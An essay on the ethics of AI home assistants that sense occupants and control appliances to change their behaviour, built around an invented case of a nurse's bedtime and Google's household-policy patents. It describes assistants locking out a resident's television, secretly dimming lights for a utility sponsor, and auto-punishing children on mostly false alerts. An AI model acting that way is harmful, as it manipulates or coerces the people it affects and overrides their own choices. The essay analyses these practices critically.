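# Ethical limits of AI agents that monitor people at home and control appliances to change their behaviour

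## What a monitoring assistant is and the ideas used to judge it

A monitoring assistant is an AI agent that senses what people do at home and can speak to them or operate appliances to change their behaviour. Thermostats and voice speakers have done parts of this for years. The ethical problems start when a single system detects a behaviour, compares it with a goal, and acts on the people in the home to make their behaviour match it. Someone must then decide how far the system may go and for whose benefit.

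Take an invented evening. Maria is a nurse with an early shift tomorrow. At 11:40 pm she is on the sofa, two episodes into a series, and her alarm will go off at 5:45. Her partner Jonas bought the household's assistant and his account sets its rules, which makes him the administrator. Maria is an occupant, a word that covers anyone the assistant senses or affects, whether or not that person set it up. One of the assistant's goals is to get Maria to bed earlier, and it has five ways of going about it:

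1. Report: it records when Maria goes to bed and shows the record to her, or to Jonas.
2. Suggest: it tells her the time and mentions the early shift.
3. Adjust: it dims the living-room lights.
4. Switch off: it turns off the television, which Maria can turn straight back on.
5. Lock out: it turns off the television and refuses to turn it back on until morning.

A suggestion leaves every action to the person. Dimming the lights and switching off the television are default actions, which the assistant takes unless someone stops or reverses them. An override is the ability to stop or reverse such an action at once, and Maria still has one as long as the remote works. In a lockout, the person in the room has no override, even if Jonas still has one on his phone in another city.

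The scale ranks the steps by how much control Maria keeps over the appliances, so a step that leaves her less control isn't necessarily worse. Many people would accept dimmed lights more readily than a weekly chart of their bedtimes on a partner's phone.

### How the loop works

To turn off the television when Maria is still up, an assistant needs a goal and must collect sensor data, infer from the data that she is up, act, measure whether the action worked, and adjust for next time. Google described a full version of this loop in patent applications filed on 5 March 2015. In one of them, *Smart-home household policy implementations for facilitating occupant progress toward a goal*, Fadell, Matsuoka and colleagues (2016) describe "household policies", which are rules that smart devices carry out. A component called the household policy manager supplies the rules, collects what the devices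 detect and operates the appliances.

Household members can state a goal in a survey, such as spending less time on electronic devices or using 5% less energy each month for three months. The manager can also propose goals based on behaviour it has observed or on inputs from outside vendors and regulators. It can pass one family's home-made rules on to other homes with similar demographics. It can also link two homes so that one controls the other's rules, for example when an adult child looks after an elderly parent.

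Next the manager polls the devices to find out what each can do. A front-door lock might report that it can detect a person and lock the door, and a living-room speaker might report that it can sound an alarm. The application's television routine shows how the system draws inferences from sensor data. Sensors detect that someone is in the living room and may identify the person by voice or image. The system checks whether the television is on, using the set's own data or a camera and microphone. If the person has a viewing allowance, the system counts the time against it, and the manager can later use that count to restrict the television.

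The manager either reports its findings or acts on them. The reports include a pie chart of one household member's activities, a message on a tablet or thermostat, a voice from the smoke detector, and lights that turn red and flash. The manager can control appliances such as door locks, televisions, computers, lighting and washing machines, and it can restrict online content.

The system then measures progress, sorts it into goal met, partly met or not met, and responds with a reward or a reminder. A family that wants an extra hour together each week and manages twenty minutes gets a progress reward. Rewards can be an encouraging message, more screen time, or a notice telling other participating households in the neighbourhood that the family is doing well. If progress is lacking, the system can impose restrictions. In one example, the screen-time lockout on a boy's phone stays on until he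 has spent thirty minutes outside. Finally, the system can shift its own thresholds in steps that the household will hardly notice.

Maria's evening fits this design fairly well. Someone enters a bedtime goal, the living-room sensors detect her on the sofa, the manager compares the time with the goal, and any of the five steps can follow. The next day, the system checks whether she went to bed sooner and uses the result to choose what to do next.

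How much say she has depends on a setting. Fadell and colleagues describe a manager that can ask a user to confirm every aspect of a rule before it runs, or run rules automatically with no user control or confirmation. They also describe an intermediate "hybrid override mode", in which the user can halt an automatic rule or override parts of it. They treat the choice as a matter of how much control users like to have. That is reasonable for someone who lives alone, but Maria's home raises the harder question of which user should have that control.

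Google carried the lockout idea further. In *Smart-home automation system that suggests or automatically implements selected household policies*, Fadell, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020) claim a method for disabling the electronic devices in the part of a house that the system links with a particular occupant. One version uses a lockout feature on each device, and another first checks that the request came from a sufficiently authorised user. This application continues a second filing from that same day in March 2015, and two earlier applications in the chain became granted patents. So engineers at a large company thought lockout was worth protecting. But a patent shows what its inventors designed, and does not show that Google ever sold it. Patent drafters also tend to list every variation they can think of, which is why nearly every feature in these documents "may" happen "in some embodiments".

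### What household assistants can do in late 2026

Companies sell the parts of a monitoring assistant, mostly under more modest descriptions. Amazon (2026) announced a new Echo Dot speaker in October whose built-in hub connects the Alexa assistant to lights, locks and thermostats. It also announced a version of its Echo Studio speaker with a camera. Alexa can use the camera to recognise a cereal box that someone holds up, or to let the owner see the room remotely.

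The product most relevant to Maria's problem is Amazon's Echo Time, a bedside clock with no camera. It detects sleep without a wearable and tries to wake the user during lighter sleep (Steele, *Amazon's Echo Time is a $200 camera-free smart clock*, 2026). The children's version has sleep schedules that parents control.

Google's home cameras can recognise familiar faces and particular sounds, and both functions were upgraded in June, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*. Gemini for Home, which is replacing the older Google Assistant, takes spoken commands for devices around the house. In November, Google's early-access tools began letting people's own AI agents create and update household automations, as Keverenge noted in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (2026). Such an agent isn't limited to routines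 the manufacturer designed, so an administrator could presumably ask for a bedtime routine and leave the agent to work out the details.

Google's *Set up Digital Wellbeing* help page describes restrictions such as screen-time limits, device pauses and a mode called Downtime, during which speakers and displays ignore most commands but alarms and timers keep working. Downtime is a self-imposed break for the person who scheduled it in the app, but it is close to a lockout for anyone else in the room who has no access to the app.

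None of these products picks a bedtime for an adult and enforces it, but it seems that existing technology could now be configured to do so.

### Autonomy, coercion and nudges

Autonomy is, roughly, a person's capacity to run her life by goals and values that she accepts on reflection. Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*, notes that something can stop a person from getting what she wants without affecting her relationship to her own values. For example, if the assistant gives Maria the wrong time and she goes to bed an hour early, she hasn't followed her plan, but her values haven't changed. Dworkin leaves open whether this reduces her autonomy or something else, such as the voluntariness of her choice. An assistant that slowly changed what Maria wanted from her evenings would interfere more deeply, because it would affect her relationship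 to her own values.

Coercion, in the strict sense, attaches a penalty to an option, usually through a threat. Compulsion removes the option. Everyday speech calls both coercion, which is fine for most purposes, but the two can fall at different points on the five-step scale. Lockout is compulsion. Coercion can occur much lower on the scale, for instance if the assistant tells Maria that one more episode will go on the chart Jonas sees, which is only a report with a threat attached. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the starting point for most of this debate, counted social pressure among the means of control. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* quotes him setting "the moral coercion of public opinion" beside legal penalties. The notice to the neighbours in Google's list of rewards seems to involve the same kind of pressure.

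The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Examples include placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria and enrolling staff in a pension plan they can opt out of. Sunstein's list of nudges is very broad and includes reminders, warnings and satellite navigation. By that standard, an assistant nudges when it makes a suggestion or dims the lights. Nudges are supposed to be easy to avoid, so switching off the television counts if the resident can turn it back on with one press, but not if doing so takes three menus and a password. Locking an appliance so that the resident can't use it forbids an option, so it can't be a nudge.

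Manipulation is the least settled of these ideas. It is influence by means other than reasons or force, and theorists disagree about whether its defining feature is secrecy, trickery or carelessness about reasons.

### What makes an act paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism says that someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will be good for that person.

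In the bedtime case, whether the first condition is met depends on what the assistant does. A suggestion interferes very little, just as a warning on a cigarette packet does not limit a smoker's liberty (the comparison is Dworkin's). Lockout clearly interferes. Turning the television off falls in between. If Maria can restart it with one press, she loses only a few seconds, and it would be an exaggeration to call that a loss of liberty. It would be more reasonable to call it one if the television turned off six times in one night.

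Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" more loosely, calling their programme "libertarian paternalism" because it aims at the chooser's own good while leaving every option open. Dworkin replies that "benevolence" would do just as well, since their definition doesn't require any interference. The stricter definition is more useful for household assistants because it separates a reminder from a locked television, while the looser one groups them together.

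The second condition, acting without consent, covers more than acting against an objection, because a person may not know that anything is happening. Lights that dim too slowly for Maria to notice would meet it even though she never complains. If she had set up the lockout herself on Sunday, she would seem to have consented, but that would be less clear on Thursday night, when she wants the television back.

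The third condition concerns a belief. To apply it to an AI agent, it is enough to find the person or company whose goal the agent is carrying out and ask why they wanted it, without settling whether the agent itself has beliefs.

Mill thought that a competent adult's own good was never reason enough to force her to do something. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* quotes him as writing, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He thought only preventing harm to others could justify using power over someone against his will. Mill was writing mainly about governments, but his reasoning also applies elsewhere. He worried that states would abuse their power in the name of protecting people, and that outsiders would get wrong what is good for someone else. The second worry clearly applies in the home, where the assistant can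 record that Maria slept for five hours but can't detect that the last hour on the sofa is the only one in the day she gets to herself.

Mill allowed one sort of exception. If a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and there is no time or no common language to warn him, others may hold him back, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, based soft paternalism on cases like this. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his rule that the state may prevent self-harming conduct only when it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. Feinberg even argued that this isn't really paternalism, a remark that *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* discusses. If the man knows about the damage and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, while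 a hard paternalist might still stop him.

Soft paternalism permits the assistant, for example, to pause Maria's television, tell her it is past midnight and ask whether she wants to carry on watching. She may have lost track of time, in which case the pause helps her. If she says yes, the programme resumes. Keeping the television off after a clear yes is hard paternalism. If she were heavily sedated or badly confused, her yes would count for less, and soft paternalism could permit the assistant to intervene more.

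People who defend hard paternalism have several arguments. The simplest is that it sometimes does more good than harm. Another is that restricting a person now can protect her ability to run her life later, which is roughly the conclusion Arneson attributes to an early paper of Dworkin's. A third is based on what people would agree to if they thought clearly about their own weaknesses. Many of us know that we give too little weight to the future, and might accept compulsory seat belts for that reason. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, sets out opponents' two main replies. One is that a general permission to interfere will do more harm in the long run than refusing it. The other is that adults have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates even when the results are good.

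The opponents seem to have the stronger argument about an ordinary late night in front of the television, since the harm is only that Maria is tired on Friday. Seat belts are a poor precedent because wearing one barely inconveniences the driver, while the lockout takes away Maria's evening.

### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

Soft and hard paternalism differ in whether the person's choice was informed and voluntary. Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong paternalism, according to whether the person is supposedly wrong about means or ends. Weak paternalism accepts her goals and stops her from defeating them, while strong paternalism replaces the goals. Making a driver wear a seat belt is weak paternalism if he prefers safety to convenience, because it serves his own goal. A helmet law is strong paternalism when applied to a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind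 in her hair to a lower risk of death.

Sending Maria to bed is interference about means if she has said that she wants to be rested for early shifts and keeps failing. It is interference about ends if she has thought about it and would rather watch her series and be tired the next day. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a related distinction between a person who is mistaken by a standard within her own evaluative outlook, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, and one who is mistaken only by a standard wholly outside it.

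The two distinctions are independent. Suppose Maria wants to be rested, knows what time it is, and presses play anyway. Her choice is informed and, by most standards, voluntary, so a lockout that overrode it would be hard paternalism. But it would still be about means, because it would serve her own goal of being rested. This is probably the most common bedtime case, and it is the one where decent people disagree most.

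An assistant is badly placed to tell these cases apart because its sensors detect the same thing in each, one adult on a sofa with the television on at 12:40. Asking her provides better evidence than watching her. Some designs also apply outside standards without identifying them as such. In an example from Fadell and colleagues, the system detects that a household eats together less often than families with similar demographics and suggests this as an area for improvement. The household then decides whether to adopt the goal. That decision is morally important because, without it, the system would use the average family as the standard for what this family ought to want.

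### Paternalism without manipulation, and the reverse

An assistant can be paternalistic without being manipulative, though people often confuse the two charges. For example, the assistant might announce, "It's midnight. I'm turning the television off because you need the sleep, and it won't come back on before six." This is highly paternalistic, because the assistant is acting for Maria's own good in a way she never agreed to and can't stop. It isn't manipulative, because she knows what is happening, who is doing it and why.

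In another case, the lights dim and warm very gradually from ten o'clock, so that Maria feels sleepy and believes the feeling is her own tiredness. Jonas's electricity supplier pays for the feature to reduce late-evening demand. On most accounts this is manipulation, because the influence works only if she doesn't notice it. It isn't paternalism, because nobody is doing it for Maria's good. If Jonas had set up the same dimming out of concern for her health, it would be both manipulation and paternalism.

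The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling Maria about the dimming removes most of what was manipulative about it, but the lockout still restricts her just as much if she is told about it.

### When the goal belongs to somebody else

The electricity supplier in that example is a sponsor, an outside party whose goals the assistant also serves. Manufacturers and insurers can be sponsors too. The Google design included sponsors from the start. Fadell and colleagues mention controlling devices across a neighbourhood or region for demand-response programmes, in which a utility cuts consumption when the grid is under strain. They also mention sending statistics about device use to outside entities that may have paid for the data.

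An action taken for the sponsor's sake fails the third condition for paternalism, because the reason for it is not the occupant's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point about nudges that serve the general good, such as pictures of starving infants that prompt people to give to charity. The sponsor therefore can't defend the action as being for the occupant's own good and has to offer another defence, though failing the condition doesn't in itself make the action better or worse.

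The most obvious justification for a utility to control home appliances is preventing harm to others. If the network is about to fail, switching off thousands of televisions and air conditioners might prevent a blackout that would hurt people, and even Mill could accept some compulsion in that case. On a normal evening, Maria's television endangers nobody, so the utility needs her agreement, presumably in return for a lower bill, and Jonas's agreement doesn't obviously count as hers. An insurer that wants fewer claims has a weaker case. Its loss when a customer sleeps badly is a business cost, so almost its only justification is a contract that the customer understood and could refuse.

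The people Maria lives with can also have interests at stake. If the noise keeps Jonas awake, turning the volume down at midnight protects him, and whether that is fair is a question about sharing a flat. Maria's patients also have an interest in her being rested, but it would take a strong argument to show that this entitles anyone to control what happens in her living room.

Real cases will mix these motives. An insurer can believe that more sleep is good for its customers and also want the savings. Dworkin raises a similar problem about laws that a legislature passes for paternalistic reasons even though it has sufficient reasons of another kind. One way to handle this is to ask whether each reason would justify the action alone. If neither care for Maria nor cost control justifies the insurer's lockout, it is hard to see how the two together would justify it.

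## Watching the household and drawing inferences

The assistant first has to work out what Maria is doing, whoever's goal it serves. Its software uses the raw signal from a microphone or camera to recognise an activity, such as watching television. It may then infer a state from the activity, for example that Maria is tired, ill or avoiding her partner. Finally, it judges that something should change.

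Each inference reveals more about the person being monitored than the one before, and each can be wrong. The errors also compound. As an invented example, suppose the software identifies the right person 90% of the time, the right activity 90% of the time and the right mood 70% of the time. Even before it judges the person's behaviour, it will get all three right only 57% of the time if the errors are independent.

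### From a sound to a verdict

*Monitoring and reporting household activities in the smart home* (Fadell, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2018) describes these steps room by room. It is a granted Google patent, filed on the same day in March 2015 as the applications on household policies. The system guesses from the pitch of three voices that a man, a woman and a girl live in the house. Clicking keys and shuffling papers suggest that someone is working. The system also takes account of the room, since a person in the dining room is more likely to be eating than watching television. This is sensible, although the system will misclassify people who do paperwork at the dining table.

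In the bathroom, the system can recognise toothbrushing by its sound and record how long and how fast someone brushes. Families don't ordinarily keep such records, so the intrusion starts well before the system tries to infer anyone's mood.

The system also has to identify who is in the room. In one example, a living-room camera has a 50% chance of correctly identifying a girl called Sydney. Fadell and colleagues handle this with a confidence threshold, so the rule that locks the front door when Sydney is home alone doesn't run until the system has enough confidence that she is. If confidence stays low, the system suggests brighter lighting, extra sensors or a better position for an existing one. In one illustration, moving a sensor from a bathroom to a bedroom raises confidence from 63% to 98%. This design usually reduces errors by monitoring people more closely, so a woman who complains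 that the assistant keeps mistaking her for her daughter may end up with a sensor in her bedroom.

Emotion inference has the same problem. The simple version treats laughter as a sign of happiness and crying as a sign of sadness. The tailored version uses what the system has learned about one person. For example, Sue cries both when she is happy and when she is sad, so crying alone is weak evidence, but she usually smiles when she is happy and keeps a straight face when she is sad. If the system detects tears and a straight face, it infers that Sue is sad. This reasoning is clearly better, but it requires a camera on Sue's face and a history of her crying.

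The patent's legal claims centre on children and cover a device that reports "potential mischief" when a child is unsupervised by an adult and is whispering or quiet. Elsewhere, Fadell and colleagues describe mischief as "activities that should not be occurring". A microphone cannot detect whether an activity should be occurring, because that depends on what the family allows.

The patent's longer description is more careful than its claims. In the description, the system listens for whispering or silence while the children are moving about, and it can rule out mischief if they are reading or in a library. It treats mischief as more likely if they are near the liquor cabinet or alone in their parents' bedroom. The main claims include none of these conditions, so as worded they would cover a system that infers mischief when a child is asleep in an otherwise empty room. A real product would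 surely add some conditions, since a claim only defines what Google can stop others from making. The system can respond to suspected mischief with a spoken warning, perhaps through the smoke detector, and could mistakenly warn two sisters who are planning a surprise for their father's birthday.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate mischief detector would mostly raise false alarms if mischief is rare. For example, if mischief were going on in 1% of the quiet periods in a house, and the detector caught 90% of those cases but wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent periods, about 85% of its alarms would be false.

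Over 1,000 quiet periods, 10 involve mischief and the detector flags 9 of them. Of the 990 innocent periods, it flags about 50. That makes about 59 alerts, of which 9 are right:

(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the alerts are right. A detector that caught all the real mischief would raise that only to 17%. Reducing false flags would help more, but their rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alerts to be right. Accuracy also depends on how often the children misbehave. If they were up to something in 10% of quiet periods, two-thirds of the same detector's alerts would be right.

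Whether it is good enough for 15% of alerts to be correct depends on what follows an alert. That rate would be fine for a fire alarm, because checking takes a minute and missing a fire can kill people. A parent who checks on the children after a mischief alert also loses very little. But if the system automatically scolds the children or takes away their screen time, about five in six of its punishments will fall on children who did nothing. Some children will also be wrongly flagged more often than others. A shy child who whispers a lot will set off the detector repeatedly, and on a monthly chart those false alerts will look like a pattern of bad behaviour.

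### How well language models read a home

Newer systems use general-purpose AI models instead of hand-written rules for much of this work. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes cameras that write short accounts of events, such as "Person leaving package on porch", and a daily summary of what happened at home. Users can search the history in ordinary language. The cameras can describe sounds such as footsteps, breaking glass, and screaming or crying, but only after something like motion or a person has triggered a recording. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a November update made the activity zones on Google's newest wired cameras more precise, to reduce false alerts.

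9to5Google tested an early version and found that its descriptions switched from a leaf blower to a rake while the reviewer was still using the leaf blower. It also cited a case from The Verge in which Gemini called a homeowner's shotgun a "garden tool". Google has since updated the product. Both mistakes were in identifying an object, which should be much easier than working out why somebody is holding it.

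*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could notice that something was wrong in a home. The benchmark has 4,400 samples, some of which are snapshots of device states and others timed sequences of events. Typical faults are a heater and an air conditioner running together, or a tap running for far too long. The team based some samples on data from real homes and generated others with GPT-5, then edited faults into half of the total.

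They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of faults the model catches). Gemini 3 Pro did best on snapshots, with 79.3%. The top score on sequences was 67.6%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also flagged 78.2% of the normal sequences as faulty. Half of the sequences were faulty, so a program that flagged every one would score 66.7%, almost as high. The models were also poor at finding the cause. Their best score for this on sequences was 0.365, where 1 means blaming exactly the right devices.

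GPT-5 did much better on snapshots, where 92.6% of its alerts were right, but half of those snapshots contained faults. It caught 68.9% of the faults and flagged 5.5% of the normal snapshots. At those rates, only about 11% of its alerts would be right in a house where 1% of snapshots contained faults.

Zou and colleagues tested models from 2025. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and would presumably score higher, and even the older ones improved when the prompt included a few worked examples. These scores are therefore a weak basis for objecting to assistants that monitor the home. The base-rate problem will last longer, because it comes from how rare the events are. *SmartBench* also covers only taps and heaters, where somebody can check the answer, and it is harder to check an inference about why Maria is still on the sofa.

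### Guessing at motives

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer people's motives. It takes screenshots of someone's computer use for at least four days, and AI models turn these into plain observations. A model then groups each day's observations into "insights" about why the person acts as she does, and groups those again across days. The same observation can support different insights. For example, a woman who juggles administrative tasks may be overcommitting herself if she keeps volunteering for more, or procrastinating if her most important work sits unfinished.

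Nine people gave 174 ratings, from −3 to +3, of statements about themselves. For accuracy, statements about their motives averaged 1.30 and statements from an earlier system that mostly records facts and preferences averaged 1.72, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. For depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who the person is, the motive statements averaged 1.17 and the others −0.37. In a follow-up study with twelve other people, one participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion.

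The study had only nine participants, and people tend to readily accept general descriptions of themselves. Computer screens also contain far more of a person's words and plans than a living-room sensor could pick up, so the accuracy may not carry over to the home. Still, the result suggests that software can make guesses about people's motives that they recognise as true. That makes monitoring more intrusive, since the software can infer something Maria hasn't yet admitted to herself. Jonas might also read the inference before she does, whereas the study's participants read statements about themselves.

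The system also made errors. One insight treated the time a man spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two were in tension but not that this was bad, and the insight left him wondering whether he had a problem. The screenshots could not show that research should come first. The system added that judgment, and Zhao and colleagues mention the risk of paternalism here. Another participant found several statements skewed because the system had only observed her during spring break. An assistant that first observed Maria during a run of night shifts could make the same mistake. The two participants could at least read the statements and disagree, which a person can't do if they never see the assistant's conclusions.

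### How people act when they know about the sensors

Even if every inference were correct, monitoring could still change life in the home, because people may act differently when they know someone is observing them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. *Privacy Barriers in Health Monitoring*, a scoping review, found no sign that the studies it selected had examined it.

The longest study of surveillance in ordinary homes comes from Finland. Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, put video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households and logged the use of computers, smartphones, televisions and customer cards. Aalto University's summary, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), covers the full twelve months. The surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger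 in all but one of the twelve participants. One household dropped out at six months because the loss of privacy had become unbearable. On a standard scale, though, the effects were far less severe than depression or alcoholism.

Participants' stress levelled off after about three months. The researchers' explanation was that almost everyone had changed their habits to control what the system could record. Some hid activities from the sensors, and some moved them out of the house. The stress may therefore have stopped rising partly because people had given things up at home, so the levelling off doesn't show that the monitoring was harmless. An unexpected social event could also upset the new routines.

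The study can't show how common any of this is, because its participants were twelve people who answered an internet advertisement. They may also have minded surveillance less than most people do, in which case the study understates the effect.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring changes people's behaviour little. *How we browse* (2021) recorded people's web browsing for two weeks, and only 2 of 31 participants said they had altered their behaviour. Their level of activity didn't change significantly over the fortnight, but that comparison would miss a change that began on the first day and lasted to the end. A browser extension is also easier to forget than a camera above the sofa. In *Exploring the Parkinson patients’ perspective on home-based video recording for movement analysis*, 62% of patients thought a camera at home would probably influence their behaviour for a while, after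 which they would go back to normal.

People may also misjudge how much monitoring affects them. In the experiment in *Big brother*, cameras affected how quickly participants could detect where another person was looking, although the participants felt only very mildly watched.

This is a problem for the assistant as well as for Maria, because if she starts watching her series on her phone in the bedroom, the living-room sensor data will make it look as if she went to sleep earlier.

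### Why the home might deserve special protection

*The smart home, a true home?* argues that people at home normally don't think about whether anyone can see them, but a sensor on the ceiling makes them wonder. An older woman might start getting dressed in a different spot, one she thinks the sensor doesn't cover. On this argument, she is harmed as soon as she has to think about being seen, even if no one ever looks at the data.

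People can get away from cameras at work by going home, but they have no such retreat from cameras at home. A home also exposes nearly every part of a life in one place, including sleep, illness, quarrels and sex. Even mundane data can be revealing. Persaud (2026) notes in *Most smart appliances collect data* that appliance usage information may give a detailed picture of someone's life once a company combines it with other sources.

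Many people seem to treat their own home differently. The older residents interviewed for *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities* linked their tolerance of cameras to their health and to living in such a facility, and said they wouldn't have agreed to cameras in their former homes. One patient in *Co-constructing stories with patients with heart failure*, asked to imagine a home full of sensors, compared it to wearing a prison anklet.

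A weakness of this argument is that people also come to harm in private. They fall at home and nobody hears them, and violent partners rely on not being seen. A rule that only kept outsiders out would protect the abuser along with the victim. It seems better to protect each person in the home, including from the others who live there. By that standard, there is little wrong with a fall detector that Maria chose for herself, but a bedtime chart that Jonas reads without asking her is more objectionable.

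### When no data leave the house

Engineers can address much of the worry about privacy. A device inside the home can analyse the signals and send nothing out (local processing), and the system can collect only what its purpose requires (data minimisation). Fadell and colleagues describe a household policy manager that doesn't communicate with the internet and can receive its rules through a USB port or storage card. Designers can also use coarser sensors. To find out when Maria goes to bed, an assistant could use a pressure pad under the mattress, which can't record her face or her conversations.

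A manufacturer can't sell, leak or give the police data it never received, and an insurer can't use that data to price a policy. Coarser sensors also rule out some inferences permanently, whereas a manufacturer could drop a promise not to analyse video for emotions in its next software update. These sensors are less accurate, since a simple pad may not be able to tell one resident from another and a silhouette would hide a smile. If they can't detect mood reliably, that is arguably a reason to stop inferring it.

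People may change their behaviour even around coarser sensors. In *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, Morgan, Tonkin and colleagues (2022) had 24 people, half of them with Parkinson's, live for five days in a house fitted with sensors. Cameras in the kitchen, hall, dining room and living room captured silhouettes, and participants could pause the recording or delete data on a tablet. They found the system broadly acceptable and liked the wristbands least, but they noticed changes in their own behaviour. They suggested camera-free times and spaces for anyone who used the system at home.

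The silhouette cameras may not have caused those changes. The researchers also recorded high-resolution video for one to three hours a day, the participants weren't in their own homes, and some stayed there during pandemic lockdowns. But the cancer patients in *Needs of Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy* had similar reservations. They could accept bedside pressure sensors, but most rejected video even at greatly reduced resolution.

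Monitoring can still cause harm when the data is processed locally. Suppose Jonas puts an offline box in the hall cupboard. He can still read on its screen when Maria went to bed. The software can still wrongly conclude that she is avoiding him, and just as many of its alarms will be false. If the box controls the television, it can act on those mistakes. Maria knows the box is there, so she may still change how she lives. The offline manager in Google's patent also works with pattern detection, which in one example finds that people leave the tap running while they brush their teeth.

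The sealed box helps Maria least when the person she wants privacy from lives with her. Google offers its camera descriptions and searchable history only to adult administrators of the home, so other occupants can appear in a record they can't search. In *Respectful Things*, Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2018) ask whether a household device should let partners keep secrets from each other, and point out that either answer could cause tension, depending on the family. Keeping the data at home doesn't settle this, and neither does Jonas's consent, because who has to agree to monitoring is a separate question.

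Some occupants have much less power than Maria. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, studied homes in Jordan that employ domestic workers, most of whom are migrant women. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and did 28 more in 2025, after the country introduced a data protection law. Householders had shifted from justifying their monitoring as security to calling it legal, because the law was vague about private homes. Workers adapted to heavier monitoring and had few ways to resist it, which isn't surprising, since they need their employer's written approval to resign or change jobs. The interviews don't show how common such monitoring is, but they show a harm that a sealed box wouldn't prevent, because the employer is the one watching.

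Data minimisation could protect people better if designers applied it to an assistant's conclusions as well as its recordings. An assistant meant to get Maria to bed could check the time and whether the television is on, and remind her about the early shift. It could keep no record of the evening, so Jonas would have to ask her if he wanted to know how late she had stayed up.

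## Suggestions and the line between advice and manipulation

Reminding Maria of tomorrow's shift is one of the gentlest ways a monitoring assistant can try to change her behaviour. But an assistant could wrong her with words alone, by inventing a health risk or by holding its message back until she is too tired to argue, even if she could still use the remote as normal.

The usual charge in such cases is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an example in which Irving has not given Tonya good enough reasons to do what he wants. He could charm her, exaggerate, nag, sulk, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgment. People often call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common, since some depend on secrecy and others are done openly. The choice of theory matters for a household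 assistant because it affects which messages count as manipulation.

### Influence that stays hidden

A popular view, especially in writing about technology, is that manipulation is hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an influential version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. The manipulator typically finds a weak point in how someone makes decisions, such as a fear, a bias or a bad moment, and secretly exploits it.

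This view clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. If Jonas argues with Maria about her bedtime or threatens to cancel the streaming subscription, she knows what he is doing and can take it into account, which she can't do if he has the lights dim too slowly for her to notice. An influence need not count as hidden just because she doesn't understand the psychology behind it. A smoker can understand why a picture of a diseased lung is on a cigarette packet without knowing why it is off-putting.

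Some manipulation seems to be completely open. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects several cases. In one, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In one of Klenk's own, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

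Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that if the daughter couldn't resist, her father coerced her. If she could, they can say, she gave in to a bad reason, as people often do, and the decision was still hers. This reply seems strained because the father issued no threat that left her without an acceptable choice, and it seems wrong to treat his weekend of guilt as just another argument she found convincing. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* also argues that coercion can't account for every case of open influence.

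Klenk has a second objection. If manipulation has to be hidden, a customer who sees through a salesman's trick hasn't been manipulated, so whether the salesman is a manipulator depends on how alert his customers are. It would also be tempting to fight manipulation by teaching the public to spot it, which is easier than restraining the people who do it. An assistant's manufacturer could then respond to every complaint with a leaflet on how to spot manipulation. The defenders can answer this objection better than the first. They can judge the practice instead of the individual result, and condemn any method that most people could be expected to miss, even if Maria happens to notice it. This reply still doesn't help with the case of the father.

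### Leading someone into a mistake

Robert Noggle's theory treats manipulation as a kind of trickery but does not require it to be secret. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. A person acts manipulatively when she tries to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on the decision they are making. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

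This covers open tactics. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel wants Chinese food, so he sulks. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he needn't be deceiving her about anything. He is using her sympathy to give his preference more weight than it should have on her night.

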